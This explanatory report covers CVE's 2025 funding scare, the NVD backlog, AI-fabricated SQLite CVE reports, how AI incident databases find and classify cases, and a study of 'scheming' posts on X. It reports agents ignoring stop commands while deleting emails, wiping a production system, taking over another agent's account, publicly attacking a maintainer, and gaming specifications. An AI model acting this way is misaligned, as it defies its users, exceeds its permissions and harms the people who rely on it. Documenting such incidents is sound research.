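On 15 April 2025 Yosry Barsoum of MITRE warned the CVE Board, a group of outside experts and officials who advise the programme, that its funding was about to lapse. He expected harm to national vulnerability databases, security tools, incident response and critical infrastructure. The letter leaked almost immediately, according to a board member's account in runZero's *CVE Marches On* (2025). Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA quoted by eSecurity Planet, compared losing CVE to tearing the card catalogue out of every library at once. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that MITRE would keep existing records online but add no new ones after 16 April, according to what MITRE told reporters.

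CISA extended the contract that evening. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reports that the $57.8 million contract already included an option to continue until 16 March 2026, so CISA only had to use it. Poor administration may therefore have had as much to do with the scare as a lack of money, although the agency was also facing deep cuts.

People began to build alternatives within a day. Some board members announced a non-profit CVE Foundation to make the programme less dependent on a single government. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre launched a decentralised numbering system, as The Stack reported in *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*. VulnCheck, a company that sells information on vulnerabilities, reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the supply stopped. No one had made a similar effort when OSVDB stopped adding entries.

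The extension ran out in March 2026 without a crisis. The CVE Board's minutes for 21 January 2026 recorded that there was "no funding cliff in March". According to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and the programme appeared to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a board member who had helped to found the CVE Foundation, understood that CVE had previously competed for leftover money. The foundation began to reconsider its plans because Allor now thought it made more sense to work with the existing programme than to fight it.

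The public cannot check how stable the new arrangement is. MITRE refused a board member's repeated requests to see the contract, and a freedom of information request had gone unanswered.

Congress might give CVE a firmer basis. In June 2026, DiMolfetta reported a plan to write CISA's role in CVE into law through the annual defence bill (*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, CISA officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026). Board members had voiced the same worry about earlier draft language in January. A law would make it harder for an official to let CVE lapse by accident, but it would also tie the programme more closely to one government.

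### A backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

A CVE record contains so little that someone else has to add the missing details. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this through its National Vulnerability Database, which copies every CVE record. Until recently, NIST's analysts tried to "enrich" each record with a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products.

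NIST's analysts fell behind on the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) in early 2024 and never caught up. NIST (2026) says submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the numbering authorities published 48,185, according to The Stack. Harold Booth of NIST told a conference, "Our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

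On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every record. It now prioritises some kinds of flaw, including those that attackers are known to be exploiting, and labels the rest "lowest priority". It moved the backlog of records published before March 2026 to "Not Scheduled". It also stopped routinely scoring flaws that a numbering authority had already scored, so users depend more on what a software maker says about its own product. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record. In August the agency asked the public how to modernise the database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

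### Flaws that AI finds, and flaws that it invents

The numbers have since risen much faster. Jerry Gamblin, who helps produce an annual forecast for FIRST, an association of security response teams, found that publications from January to April 2026 ran 46% above the forecast. He raised his estimate for the year to about 65,600 in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026). The programme had already published more than 67,000 by mid-September, according to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026). VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025.

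AI is probably the main cause of the recent growth, but not the only one. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new records to searches with AI, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs*. VulnCheck credits only 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total, to Anthropic's Glasswing, the best-known project of this kind. In May, Gamblin had traced almost all of the early excess to two organisations that were publishing far more than before, though either or both may have been using AI. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* found that the monthly count began to climb faster in October 2022, too early for AI to explain.

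Many of the new flaws are serious. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its bug-finding model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. More records do not automatically mean more risk, as speakers emphasised at the CVE Program's July conference on AI (*CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026*, 2026). But VulnCheck says that attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, about 1.4%. At that rate, doubling the total would double the number exploited, perhaps from 700 to 1,400.

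SQLite, a small database program built into most phones and web browsers, received both the good and the bad kind of AI report in 2026. According to Voss, its developers released a new version in April and then faced what their release notes describe as a huge rush of AI-aided bug reports. The bugs were real, and one of the three patch releases that followed consisted mostly of fixes for them.

Then, in late July, somebody used a new account on the code-sharing site GitHub to publish dozens of detailed reports of flaws, many of them in SQLite, and obtained CVE numbers for them. The National Vulnerability Database listed several as critical. Afek Berger, a researcher at the security company JFrog, compared six of the reports with SQLite's source code and ran the attacks they described, but none worked, according to Berger's *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (2026). One report located its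 flaw in a function that did not yet exist in the version it named. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that was 2,706 lines long. Of 55 reports from the account, 54 were fabrications, and Berger believes that a language model wrote them.

Nobody had been obliged to check that the reported flaws were real. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, explained in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (2026) that most authorities numbering flaws in other people's code trust the person who reports a flaw, because they often have neither the money nor the equipment to reproduce it. In this case MITRE had assigned the numbers itself. Richard Hipp, SQLite's founder, wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026) that MITRE never contacted the project, although another contributor to the discussion said that the programme's rules required it to.

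MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July, two days after Hipp complained publicly. That was quick, but even a short delay can matter because some companies install patches automatically based on severity scores, and Red Hat had briefly rated one of the invented flaws 10 out of 10.

A software project can protect itself from bogus reports by becoming a CVE numbering authority, and a commenter on SQLite's forum said that several well-known projects had done so for that reason. Richard Hipp, SQLite's creator, looked at the instructions and decided that he already had "enough process" in his life. The network covers a small project poorly if its developers have no time for the paperwork, even if many people use their software.

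### People who count the records

Because CVE's data are free to download, outsiders can check the programme's health. Gamblin's website CVE.ICU counts the records by year. VulnCheck counted 100,222 records for 2026, and CVE.ICU showed 97,664 the next morning, perhaps because the two treat withdrawn records differently. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* breaks down the counts and severity scores by the organisation that reported each flaw, which helps to separate a real change in software from a change in one organisation's reporting habits. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had more CVEs than any other product in 2025. Its developers became a numbering authority in 2024 and give CVE numbers to a very wide range of bugs.

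Poleg, who runs a smaller tracker by himself, counted 9,919 records for July 2026, up from 3,933 a year earlier. Each time he updates, he rereads the latest three months because late entries and rejections change the totals. He warns that the counts measure reporting activity. A monthly count may therefore rise only because more people were looking.

These trackers do some work that the programme's managers have left undone. When CISA published a plan in September to improve the quality of CVE records, Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck told Starks that the agency could already measure many of the plan's proposed signs of success but did not share the results. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, complained that a large and growing share of new records have no machine-readable product identifier, and he saw nothing in the plan that would change this. A hospital's scanner cannot automatically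 match such a record to the hospital's software, so somebody has to do it by hand.

### Which differences mattered

Government money explains most of CVE's survival, largely because it allowed the programme to give everything away. OSVDB's leaders had to sell data to companies that were already taking it for free. Each step they took to protect the data made the public site less useful, which made it harder to find the volunteers and sponsors who might have saved it. Moore blamed the business model, while Martin blamed the industry. Both seem partly right, but I doubt a more welcoming OSVDB would have found a thousand regular volunteers.

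CVE's narrow scope mattered nearly as much. Martin and Lyger could keep up with new flaws, but not with the details of each one. NIST's paid analysts later tried to add full details to every CVE record, and they fell behind too. Funding alone is not enough to keep every entry complete when the number of flaws keeps growing. A short record with a dependable ID number takes much less work, and other people can add to it.

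Most of the numbering authorities joined CVE after OSVDB closed in 2016, so they matter less in explaining why CVE outlasted it. They do help explain how CVE has handled the growth since then, because MITRE could hardly have written 100,000 records in under a year by itself. Sharing the work has made the records uneven in quality, as the SQLite episode showed.

OSVDB closed even though dozens of products cited its numbers. When it stopped adding entries, most users could use CVE instead. CVE's users had no comparable alternative in 2025, which is probably why the threat of losing it provoked such a fast response.

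That dependence is also CVE's main weakness. One agency, CISA, pays for the programme, and one contractor, MITRE, runs it. The 24-member board mostly advises, and CSO Online reports that MITRE makes the final decisions. CISA has lost staff and funding, and by March 2026 it had gone more than a year without a Senate-confirmed director.

Some Europeans do not want to rely on a single American contract. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, now has its own system for identifying flaws, though it remains part of the CVE programme. Officials have reportedly discussed naming ENISA's identifier in EU law in place of CVE's. A second system would continue to issue numbers if the American one stopped. While both are running, a flaw could have two numbers, and somebody would have to match them.

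## How do AI incident databases find their cases?

Software makers describe many of their own flaws for CVE, but AI has no comparable network of developers who report their own incidents. Someone else has to notice each event, decide whether it belongs in the record and match later articles to it. People do this work at the AI Incident Database. The OECD uses language models for most of it, and its monitor has about ten times as many entries, though many are duplicates.

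### Articles that people send in

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began the AI Incident Database with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies and civil society groups. It opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can send in an article, and by mid-2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Most contributors happen to read about an incident and send in the article. Others look for incidents by setting up keyword alerts, or by using Google Translate and language models to follow the news in other languages. An editor then checks whether the article describes a specific event and whether the database already has an entry for it.

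The editors of an AI incident database can take months to add a case. On 23 February 2026, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, and ignored her commands to stop. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the case as Incident 1542, one of 148 numbers that the editors added between May and July. Incident 1526 on the same list concerns an event of 4 June, so if the editors assign numbers in order, they added Yue's case more than three months after it happened.

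Some cases take much longer to enter the database. Police in Maryland arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, allegedly because of a facial-recognition lead, and editors added the case nearly five years later. Editors cannot add a case until someone reports it publicly, so they are not responsible for all of this delay. The database publishes a chart of the time between each event and the first report about it, but the chart doesn't include the time from that report to the database entry.

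Editors also search for older cases. Daniel Atherton, who edits the database, noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election in June 2026, then searched the local press for earlier cases that the foreign media had ignored. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to conclude that Kosovo had an unusual amount of AI harm, since the cluster partly reflects where he chose to look. But most of these cases would probably never have entered the database if he had waited for submissions.

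### Language models that sort the news

The OECD's monitor entered its first phase in 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents*. It gets its news from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event". The OECD introduced the rest of the process in November 2024 and describes it in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

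Each day the monitor took in about 1,000 events that Event Registry had tagged with AI topics. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discarded those that looked irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorted the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, using only a summary of each. The models then did the same with the text of the individual articles, and each event's final label was the most common one among its articles. For example, an event first labelled an incident became a hazard if two of its three articles described only a danger.

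Another model, o3-mini, wrote the title, summary and other details from three articles in different outlets, preferably those ranked highest in their own countries. The software then found the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decided whether the new event belonged with any of them. The OECD does not mention a person approving the entry.

One of the monitor's entries, from November 2026, describes how the Socialist Party in Galicia, Spain, published an AI-generated photograph of a political opponent at a meeting, then withdrew it when fact-checkers exposed it. The entry has a three-sentence summary, a date, a country and a list of the kinds of harm involved. According to its explanation, again written by a language model, this was an incident because the photograph had already damaged the politician's reputation and withdrawing it did not undo the harm.

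The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days. The OECD chose this period to catch the peak of press coverage, and warns that the system is likely to treat later articles as separate events. This is a serious weakness because the press often covers a case of AI harm over months or years. It may report a death one month, the family's lawsuit several months later and a settlement the following year. The search for similar summaries ought to catch some of these repeats, but it evidently misses many.

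Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases involving chatbots and self-harm. For 2025, the OECD's monitor returned 77 matches in the United States, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and articles about general trends. The AI Incident Database, which has a tenth as many entries, returned 12 matches, six of which were individual cases. The smaller database won't always do better, since this was only one question and the researchers' filters may have hidden some relevant OECD entries.

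The monitor also records warnings that are not tied to a particular event. Of the ten entries dated 13 November 2026 on the OECD's *AIM* page, three report general concerns from the US Federal Reserve, the Bank of Italy and a group of AI experts. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development, and the OECD's *AIM* page from that month has two entries about this, both dated 12 September and classed as hazards. These two were well within the four-day window, so a longer window alone would not get rid of duplicates.

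The monitor publishes a reason for each label, so readers can spot some of the mistakes. In November, for example, it classed a 12-hour outage of Microsoft's email, messaging and AI services as an AI incident. The model's explanation mentioned Microsoft's denial that AI was the cause, but based the label partly on the fact that the company's AI assistant had also stopped working. By that reasoning, a power cut that shut down a chatbot could count as an AI incident.

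### AIAAIC and the MIT tracker

Charlie Pownall founded AIAAIC in 2019. The name stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, and its repository covers public disputes as well as harm, and simple algorithms as well as AI. beSpacific, a blog for researchers, describes a spreadsheet that lists each case's year, country, sector, operator and purpose, and links to a longer account on AIAAIC's website. AIAAIC calls the repository an independent, open, public interest initiative.

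Anyone can propose a case. In its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC asks for the sender's real name, promises confidentiality and says it will review the case against the repository's criteria. AIAAIC particularly wants cases in which secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash, which a database that only accepts cases of harm could easily leave out.

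Researchers were still using the repository in 2026. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) combined it with the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor to study how organisations respond to AI failures, assembling 9,705 entries. These probably cover fewer separate events, since all three collections draw heavily on the news.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database, so it will miss any incident the database has missed. It began as a tool by Simon Mylius that uses a language model to sort the database's incidents by type of risk and harm. When the AI Incident Database presented the tool, it gave two reasons for automating the sorting. A model can keep up if the number of reports grows sharply, and it can sort all the old cases again whenever researchers devise better categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which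 runs the tracker, reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it expects some errors to remain.

The table gives the most recent sizes available for each record.

| Record | Who or what selects the cases | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Contributors and human editors | 1,460 incidents in mid-2026 |
| OECD monitor | Language models | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in mid-2026; about 19,027 in total by mid-November |
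| AIAAIC | Contributors and human reviewers | More than 2,000 incidents behind its classification of harms |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Nobody separately; it uses the AI Incident Database | The same incidents as that database |

The gap between the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database is growing. The monitor grew by about 1,400 entries between mid-September and mid-November 2026, or about 23 a day. The AI Incident Database added 148 incident numbers in three months, or fewer than two a day. But its editors are adding cases faster than before. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covered 101 incident numbers for August to October 2025, and Atherton's next roundup covered 108 for the following three months.

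### Lists begun by one person

One person can try to record every case if the subject is narrow enough, as Simon Hradecky does at the Aviation Herald. In the spring of 2025, Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began a public database of AI "hallucinations" in court. Lawyers and people representing themselves had been citing precedents that chatbots had invented. By November, Charlotin had collected more than 500 cases.

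Charlotin includes a case when a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that someone relied on material an AI had made up. So the court has already done the hardest checking, much as crash investigators do for Hradecky. But the list leaves out any invented citation that no judge noticed or mentioned.

The AI Incident Database covers the same subject much more thinly. At least nine of its 148 new entries from May to July 2026 concern AI errors in court filings or rulings. Seven of those nine incidents happened in 2025 or earlier. Charlotin's list is the better source for how often courts catch invented citations, while the general database is more useful for comparing these cases with other kinds of AI failure.

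Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published a list of specification gaming examples in April 2018. Specification gaming happens when an AI system meets the literal terms of its goal in a way its designers did not want. For example, a system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets for points without finishing the race. Krakovna combined several earlier collections in a public spreadsheet and invited others to submit examples through a form. By 2020 the list had about 60.

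Most of Krakovna's examples come from research papers and hurt nobody, so an incident database would usually exclude them. But the researchers who reported them had built the systems and could usually explain what had gone wrong, which news articles about AI failures rarely do.

### Matching new reports to old incidents

Once an incident is in the AI Incident Database, editors link each later article about it by hand. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), Russo, Orlando and colleagues tested whether software could help.

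The researchers used the database as it stood on 28 October 2024, with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. They trained several language models on three-quarters of the reports and kept 475 for testing. Each model turned the text of a report and of every incident into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranked the incidents by their similarity to the report.

The best model put the right incident among its first three suggestions 98.2% of the time, compared with 58.4% for an older method that mainly counts shared words. The model's rate fell to 77.2% when it was given only headlines instead of headlines and article text. The ranking scores imply that its first suggestion was right roughly 95% of the time. Seeing the top three suggestions could therefore save an editor a lot of searching, and the model is small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

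Russo and colleagues also trained the model on growing portions of the older reports to imitate a database that expands over time. They write that performance consistently improved, but the share of right answers in the top three rose from 92.1% to 94.0%, fell to 88.3%, then rose to 95.3%.

The test was easier than an editor's real job because every report in it belonged to an incident already in the database. An editor often has to decide whether an article describes a new event, and a ranking always has a nearest match, even when none is right. Two separate lawsuits over teenagers who died after long conversations with a chatbot, for example, may read almost the same. Editors had also probably written many of the incident descriptions with the test reports in front of them, which may have made the task easier still. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet tried the system in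 the editors' actual work.

The OECD's monitor already goes further. It finds the ten closest matches, and a language model then makes the final decision. The monitor contains duplicates, which suggests that this decision is much harder to automate than the search.

### Looking for incidents in users' posts

Every method so far depends on a journalist, a court or a researcher taking an interest. Many failures of AI agents are too technical or too minor to attract that interest, but the people affected often complain online. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X, formerly Twitter, for signs of "scheming", which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers did not intend. They also included behaviour that might lead to scheming, such as ignoring a direct instruction.

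The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI together with a word suggesting scheming or shock, and included either an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model removed nearly 95% of the posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read these, along with any screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Of these posts, 895 scored 5 or more. After the researchers merged posts about the same event and removed laboratory experiments, 698 incidents remained.

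In one incident, an agent deleted a company's whole production system, which held two and a half years of student work. In another, an agent that had lost access to the chat service Discord took over a second agent's account to keep posting. The highest score, 8, went to an agent that had submitted code to matplotlib, a popular programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

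The researchers took more care over duplicates than the OECD does. They looked for matching posts up to 60 days apart and checked 14 widely shared incidents by hand. To test the scoring, two of them independently rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between Claude's scores and their combined judgement was 0.77.

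The reviewers and the model judged the same screenshots, so good agreement between them does not prove that the incidents were real. A user can fake a screenshot, or leave out the instruction that provoked the behaviour. The researchers told the model to give lower scores to jokes, promotions and ordinary mistakes, but they accept that some false reports probably got through. The total also depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, a score that allows for partial evidence or some doubt about credibility. With a cut-off of 6, only 182 would have remained.

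Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of their 698 incidents, partly because the two projects were looking for different things. In one of the incidents, a coding assistant wrote a file when it was supposed to be in read-only mode, and it is hard to see whom this harmed. The deleted production system would fit the database much better. A news-based record will keep missing cases like that unless somebody passes on the social media posts about them, which the database accepts as sources.

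### Speed, breadth and error

The study of posts includes an OpenClaw agent that deleted or archived hundreds of emails and ignored several commands to stop. This is almost certainly the Summer Yue case, which the AI Incident Database's editors added months after the evidence became public. The researchers suggest that monitoring posts could raise the alarm within minutes, but they have not shown this yet, because their study looked back over five months of posts.

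Automation also makes it easier to cover more countries. Seven of the ten OECD entries from 13 November concern Europe, including Poland, Italy and Ukraine. Atherton had to search Kosovo's press deliberately to get comparable coverage of one small country. But the OECD's software only processes articles that Event Registry supplies, and X's users are a narrow section of the public. The researchers expect them to report far more failures of coding agents than of AI in schools or hospitals.

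Language models now seem to do about as well as people at judging whether a case fits a description. Mengesha and colleagues compared a model with three or four human raters on two topics, injuries from self-driving vehicles and chatbots that encouraged self-harm. On a similar scale of agreement, the people matched one another at 0.56 and 0.68, while the model matched the people at 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers say the sample was too small to rank the model against the people. But the human scores are low enough to suggest that an editor's decision is not a perfect standard either.

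Automatic records are still bad at recognising when two entries describe the same event, which affects anyone who counts entries. Taking the OECD's 77 matches at face value would overstate the number of individual cases by a factor of about 25. A careful researcher can remove duplicates afterwards, though the work is tedious, but cannot find a case in a human-run database that never received it. The larger, messier record may therefore still be the better place to start a first search.

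## How do editors decide what counts as an AI incident?

When someone submits an article about an AI failure, an editor has to decide whether it describes an incident. A one-line definition leaves many cases unsettled. According to the AI Incident Database, aviation has clear definitions, while computer scientists and philosophers still argue over what artificial intelligence is. The database's editors therefore accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules.

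Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor published the second version of those rules on 1 October 2026. They treat the rules as defaults, so an editor may set one aside where following it would distort the evidence or make the record harder to understand. If doing so affects the date, the boundary of the event, who gets the blame or whether to name a victim, the editor should add a short note.

### The five questions

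Before creating a record, an editor answers five questions:

1. Is there a specific event? A trend, a general risk or a criticism of a product is not enough.
2. Can the editor identify an AI system? The exact model may be unknown, but a source must establish that AI was involved.
3. Did the AI help to cause what happened?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm, that went further than everyday annoyance?
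5. Is the evidence good enough? One source or more has to back up the essentials, and the editor must be able to express any doubt without resorting to guesswork.

A single source can therefore be enough, whereas Simon Hradecky of the Aviation Herald wants one official source or two unofficial ones.

Atherton and McGregor judge causation by what lawyers call a but-for test, which rules out harm that would probably have happened without the AI. The AI need not be the only or main cause, and nothing has to have malfunctioned. Fraud committed with a voice-cloning tool can count even if the tool worked exactly as its maker intended. But a leak of employee data gathered for an AI project is outside the database's scope if ordinary access controls were at fault, because no AI helped cause the leak.

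The harm can be physical, psychological, financial, reputational, political or environmental, and it doesn't have to be severe. A court filing that somebody later corrects can qualify, and so can an unjustified account suspension. A chatbot outage doesn't qualify, even if it affects thousands of people, unless it causes something worse, such as an interruption to emergency care. Editors also normally exclude forecasts, failed benchmark tests and demonstrations of security flaws that nobody has exploited.

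### A bankruptcy motion, from filing to record

Atherton and McGregor return several times to a court filing by Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street law firm. On 9 April 2026, the firm filed an emergency motion with a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, in a letter to the judge, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted that the motion contained AI hallucinations. Its lawyers had not followed the firm's AI policies, and the usual citation check had missed the errors. Another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had pointed them out.

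Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) reports roughly 40 corrections, including wrong page numbers and quotations that were not in the cases cited. The list attached to the letter has 42 entries, but only 21 concern the motion. The rest concern other documents in the same case, and the firm believes AI had nothing to do with those errors. It also thinks people made some of the mistakes in the motion, but doesn't say which.

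The case passes on all five questions. The event is a filing on a known date in a named court. The firm admits that its lawyers used AI tools, though it doesn't say which ones. Without those tools, the motion would probably not have contained the hallucinated material, although the lawyers also failed to check it. The firm apologised for the burden on the court and the parties, and that burden is enough to count as harm. The firm's signed letter is good evidence.

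It is less clear whether the errors delayed the liquidators, who were trying to trace hidden assets. Above the Law estimated that the liquidators lost a couple of weeks. According to Law360's *Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), the judge let them begin gathering information on 22 April, 13 days after the motion and four days after the letter. Nobody has shown how soon the judge would have done so if the motion had contained no errors. Editors should omit claims that their sources do not establish, and the database's description of the case does not mention a delay.

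An editor next chooses a source to build the record on. Atherton and McGregor prefer a primary public document, such as a court filing or a regulator's notice, if ordinary readers can open and understand it. They rank independent reporting with clear sourcing second, followed by specialist or local outlets that report facts of their own, and then first-hand social media posts. Among sources of similar quality, an editor should take the earliest one without a paywall. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1558*, the record of the bankruptcy motion, includes three news reports, from Reuters, the New York Times and the Guardian, and its editor's notes link to the firm's letter.

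Editors date a record to the harmful event if they can establish when it happened. For prolonged harm, they use the first documented harm or the first identifiable act in a connected series. If they cannot establish any of these dates, they use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then the first public report, and as a last resort the publication date of the source they started from. The bankruptcy record is dated 9 April, when the firm filed the motion, rather than 18 April, when the firm confessed, or 21 April, when Reuters covered it.

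The wording of the title depends on how well anyone has established the facts:

| What the sources contain | How the editor writes it |
|---|---|
| An accusation or a pending lawsuit | "Allegedly" or "reportedly" |
| An admission by the company | The admitted event as fact, with caution about anything still in dispute |
| A formal finding by a court or regulator | The finding as fact, naming the body if that helps |
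| A settlement without an admission | Still "allegedly" |
| A dispute over whether a video is AI-generated | The judgement attributed to whoever made it |

Sullivan & Cromwell admitted the errors, so the title should state them as fact, as the guide's example title does. In August 2026, the live record's title still included "Reportedly". This small inconsistency may only mean that the record predates the new version of the rules.

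An editor also tags who built the AI system, who used it and who was harmed. Sullivan & Cromwell has not disclosed which AI tools it used, so the record lists the developer only as "Generative AI developers". Above the Law reports that the firm advises OpenAI, but Atherton and McGregor warn against inferring a developer from a law firm's clients. They also prefer to describe the people harmed as a general class unless a name matters. If a local news story names an elderly person who fell for a cloned voice, for example, the database would normally record "elderly scam victims".

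### Changing one fact at a time

The same case would come out differently with small changes.

| If ... | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| the firm had caught the errors before filing | Issue, or no record | The draft had no effect outside the firm |
| people had made every error by hand | No record | The harm would have happened without AI |
| AI had drafted the motion and every citation was right | No record | Nobody suffered harm |
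| a blogger had guessed that AI was involved and nobody had confirmed it | No record yet | The evidence of AI involvement is too weak |
| the source were a study of how often lawyers cite invented cases | Issue | The study describes a pattern and no specific event |
| the judge had fined the firm in June | The same incident, with another report | The fine is a response to the original event |
| the firm had filed another such motion in a different case | A new incident, linked to this one | It is a separate event |

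Errors that the firm catches before filing are harder to classify than the table suggests, because near harm counts. When a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, the event is a near harm. A junior lawyer who spots a fake citation before filing also seems to prevent harm, but Atherton and McGregor say only that such a draft is normally a product error or an issue. Their definition of an AI system probably explains the difference. The system can include the human operators and office procedures around the software, so the firm's own citation check is a safeguard inside it, like a robot's automatic shut-off. A court clerk who refused the filing would be outside the system, so that event might well count as a near harm.

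The errors in the firm's other documents are a real example of mistakes made without AI. They reached the same court and had to be corrected in the same letter, but if the firm's account of them is accurate, they would not have been added to the database on their own.

### Issues, and a queue of rejected reports

At first, the database had no second category for dangers. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog that built up over the first two years, made up of reports that showed something about the dangers of AI but did not describe an incident. At least nine were about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at checkpoints for Palestinians. The editors were holding these reports until someone reported that the system had misidentified a person.

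The editors could have argued that the checkpoint camera system was already harming Palestinians' privacy and their right not to face discrimination. But McGregor and colleagues saw a problem with causation, because Palestinians might also say that the soldiers would harm them with or without the cameras, in which case the but-for test fails. Calling the reports an "issue" let the editors keep a record of them without listing a doubtful incident. The idea came partly from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which distinguishes a known flaw in web server software from a particular server leaking private data.

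According to the AI Incident Database, the choice between incident and issue usually depends on whether someone alleges that the event meets the stricter test for an incident. This suits a database that does not investigate, but it favours people who can get their allegations on record. A plaintiff with a lawyer can turn a hazard into an incident by filing a complaint, but a person turned back at a checkpoint has no such option if no journalist interviews them.

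### One event or several

News coverage of a single failure can go on for years, so editors need to know when not to create a new record. A later article, lawsuit, recall or apology adds a report to the existing record. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator then opens an investigation, the database should have one incident.

Some failures repeat. McGregor and colleagues imagined what would happen if every mistake by the checkpoint system became public. Each new record takes work to edit and classify, so the editors and classifiers would soon be overwhelmed. McGregor and colleagues therefore introduced the variant, a separate event that has the same AI system and causes as a known incident and results in similar harm. They proposed putting a variant's number after the incident's number, separated by a point, so the second variant of the bankruptcy case would be AIID:1558.2.

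The current rules allow variants only when all three features match. If the system involved in one of the events is unknown, editors should normally link the two as related incidents. They would normally do this with a second defective motion from Sullivan & Cromwell, since the firm has not named its tools. Editors may also give a repeated event its own record when grouping would hide a different victim, place or official response.

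Disinformation campaigns are harder to divide into incidents because one operation might produce hundreds of fake videos. Atherton and McGregor allow a single record for the whole campaign, plus separate records for videos with their own date, victim or consequences. They tell editors not to create a record for every post just to increase the total.

### Corrections, reversals and AI tools

When new facts come out, editors add reports and revise tags, but they should rewrite the description only if the essentials have changed. They must correct errors openly and never quietly change which event a record covers. Each record links to its history. A similar link would have helped in the Aviation Herald's articles when Hradecky removed his dismissal of the Azerbaijan shoot-down.

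Later reporting sometimes undermines the whole basis for a record. A supposed deepfake may turn out to be genuine, or a forensic report may turn out to be forged. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to pause an unpublished record and to revise a published one to show the doubt. Editors should not keep a confident claim about AI just because an earlier article made it. If nobody can still support the claim that AI was involved, they may have to remove the record from the incident collection.

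Editors also use AI tools, which can make the same kind of mistake as the law firm's. One of the rules covers cleaning tracking codes out of links, and the example is a link that somebody had followed from ChatGPT. Atherton and McGregor require several checks:

- An editor must open the source before relying on any quotation, date, citation or link that an AI tool supplied.
- Nobody may conclude that a case is missing from the database without searching the incident list, the likely names and their variants, and a recent copy of the data where one is available.
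- The source must say that the material was AI-generated. A suspicion, or the verdict of an unreliable detection tool, is not enough.
- The editor must keep the source's facts apart from any inference of their own, and reread the finished title and description against the source before publishing.

They also warn that two similar names may belong to different things, such as a company and its product. Editors can't undo a merge with the ordinary tools, so they must never merge two tags just because their similarity score is high. The bankruptcy record gives good reason to distrust such scores. Its automatic list of similar incidents included a defamation case about search suggestions, a fatal Tesla crash and anti-Rohingya hate speech on Facebook, none of which has much to do with invented case law.

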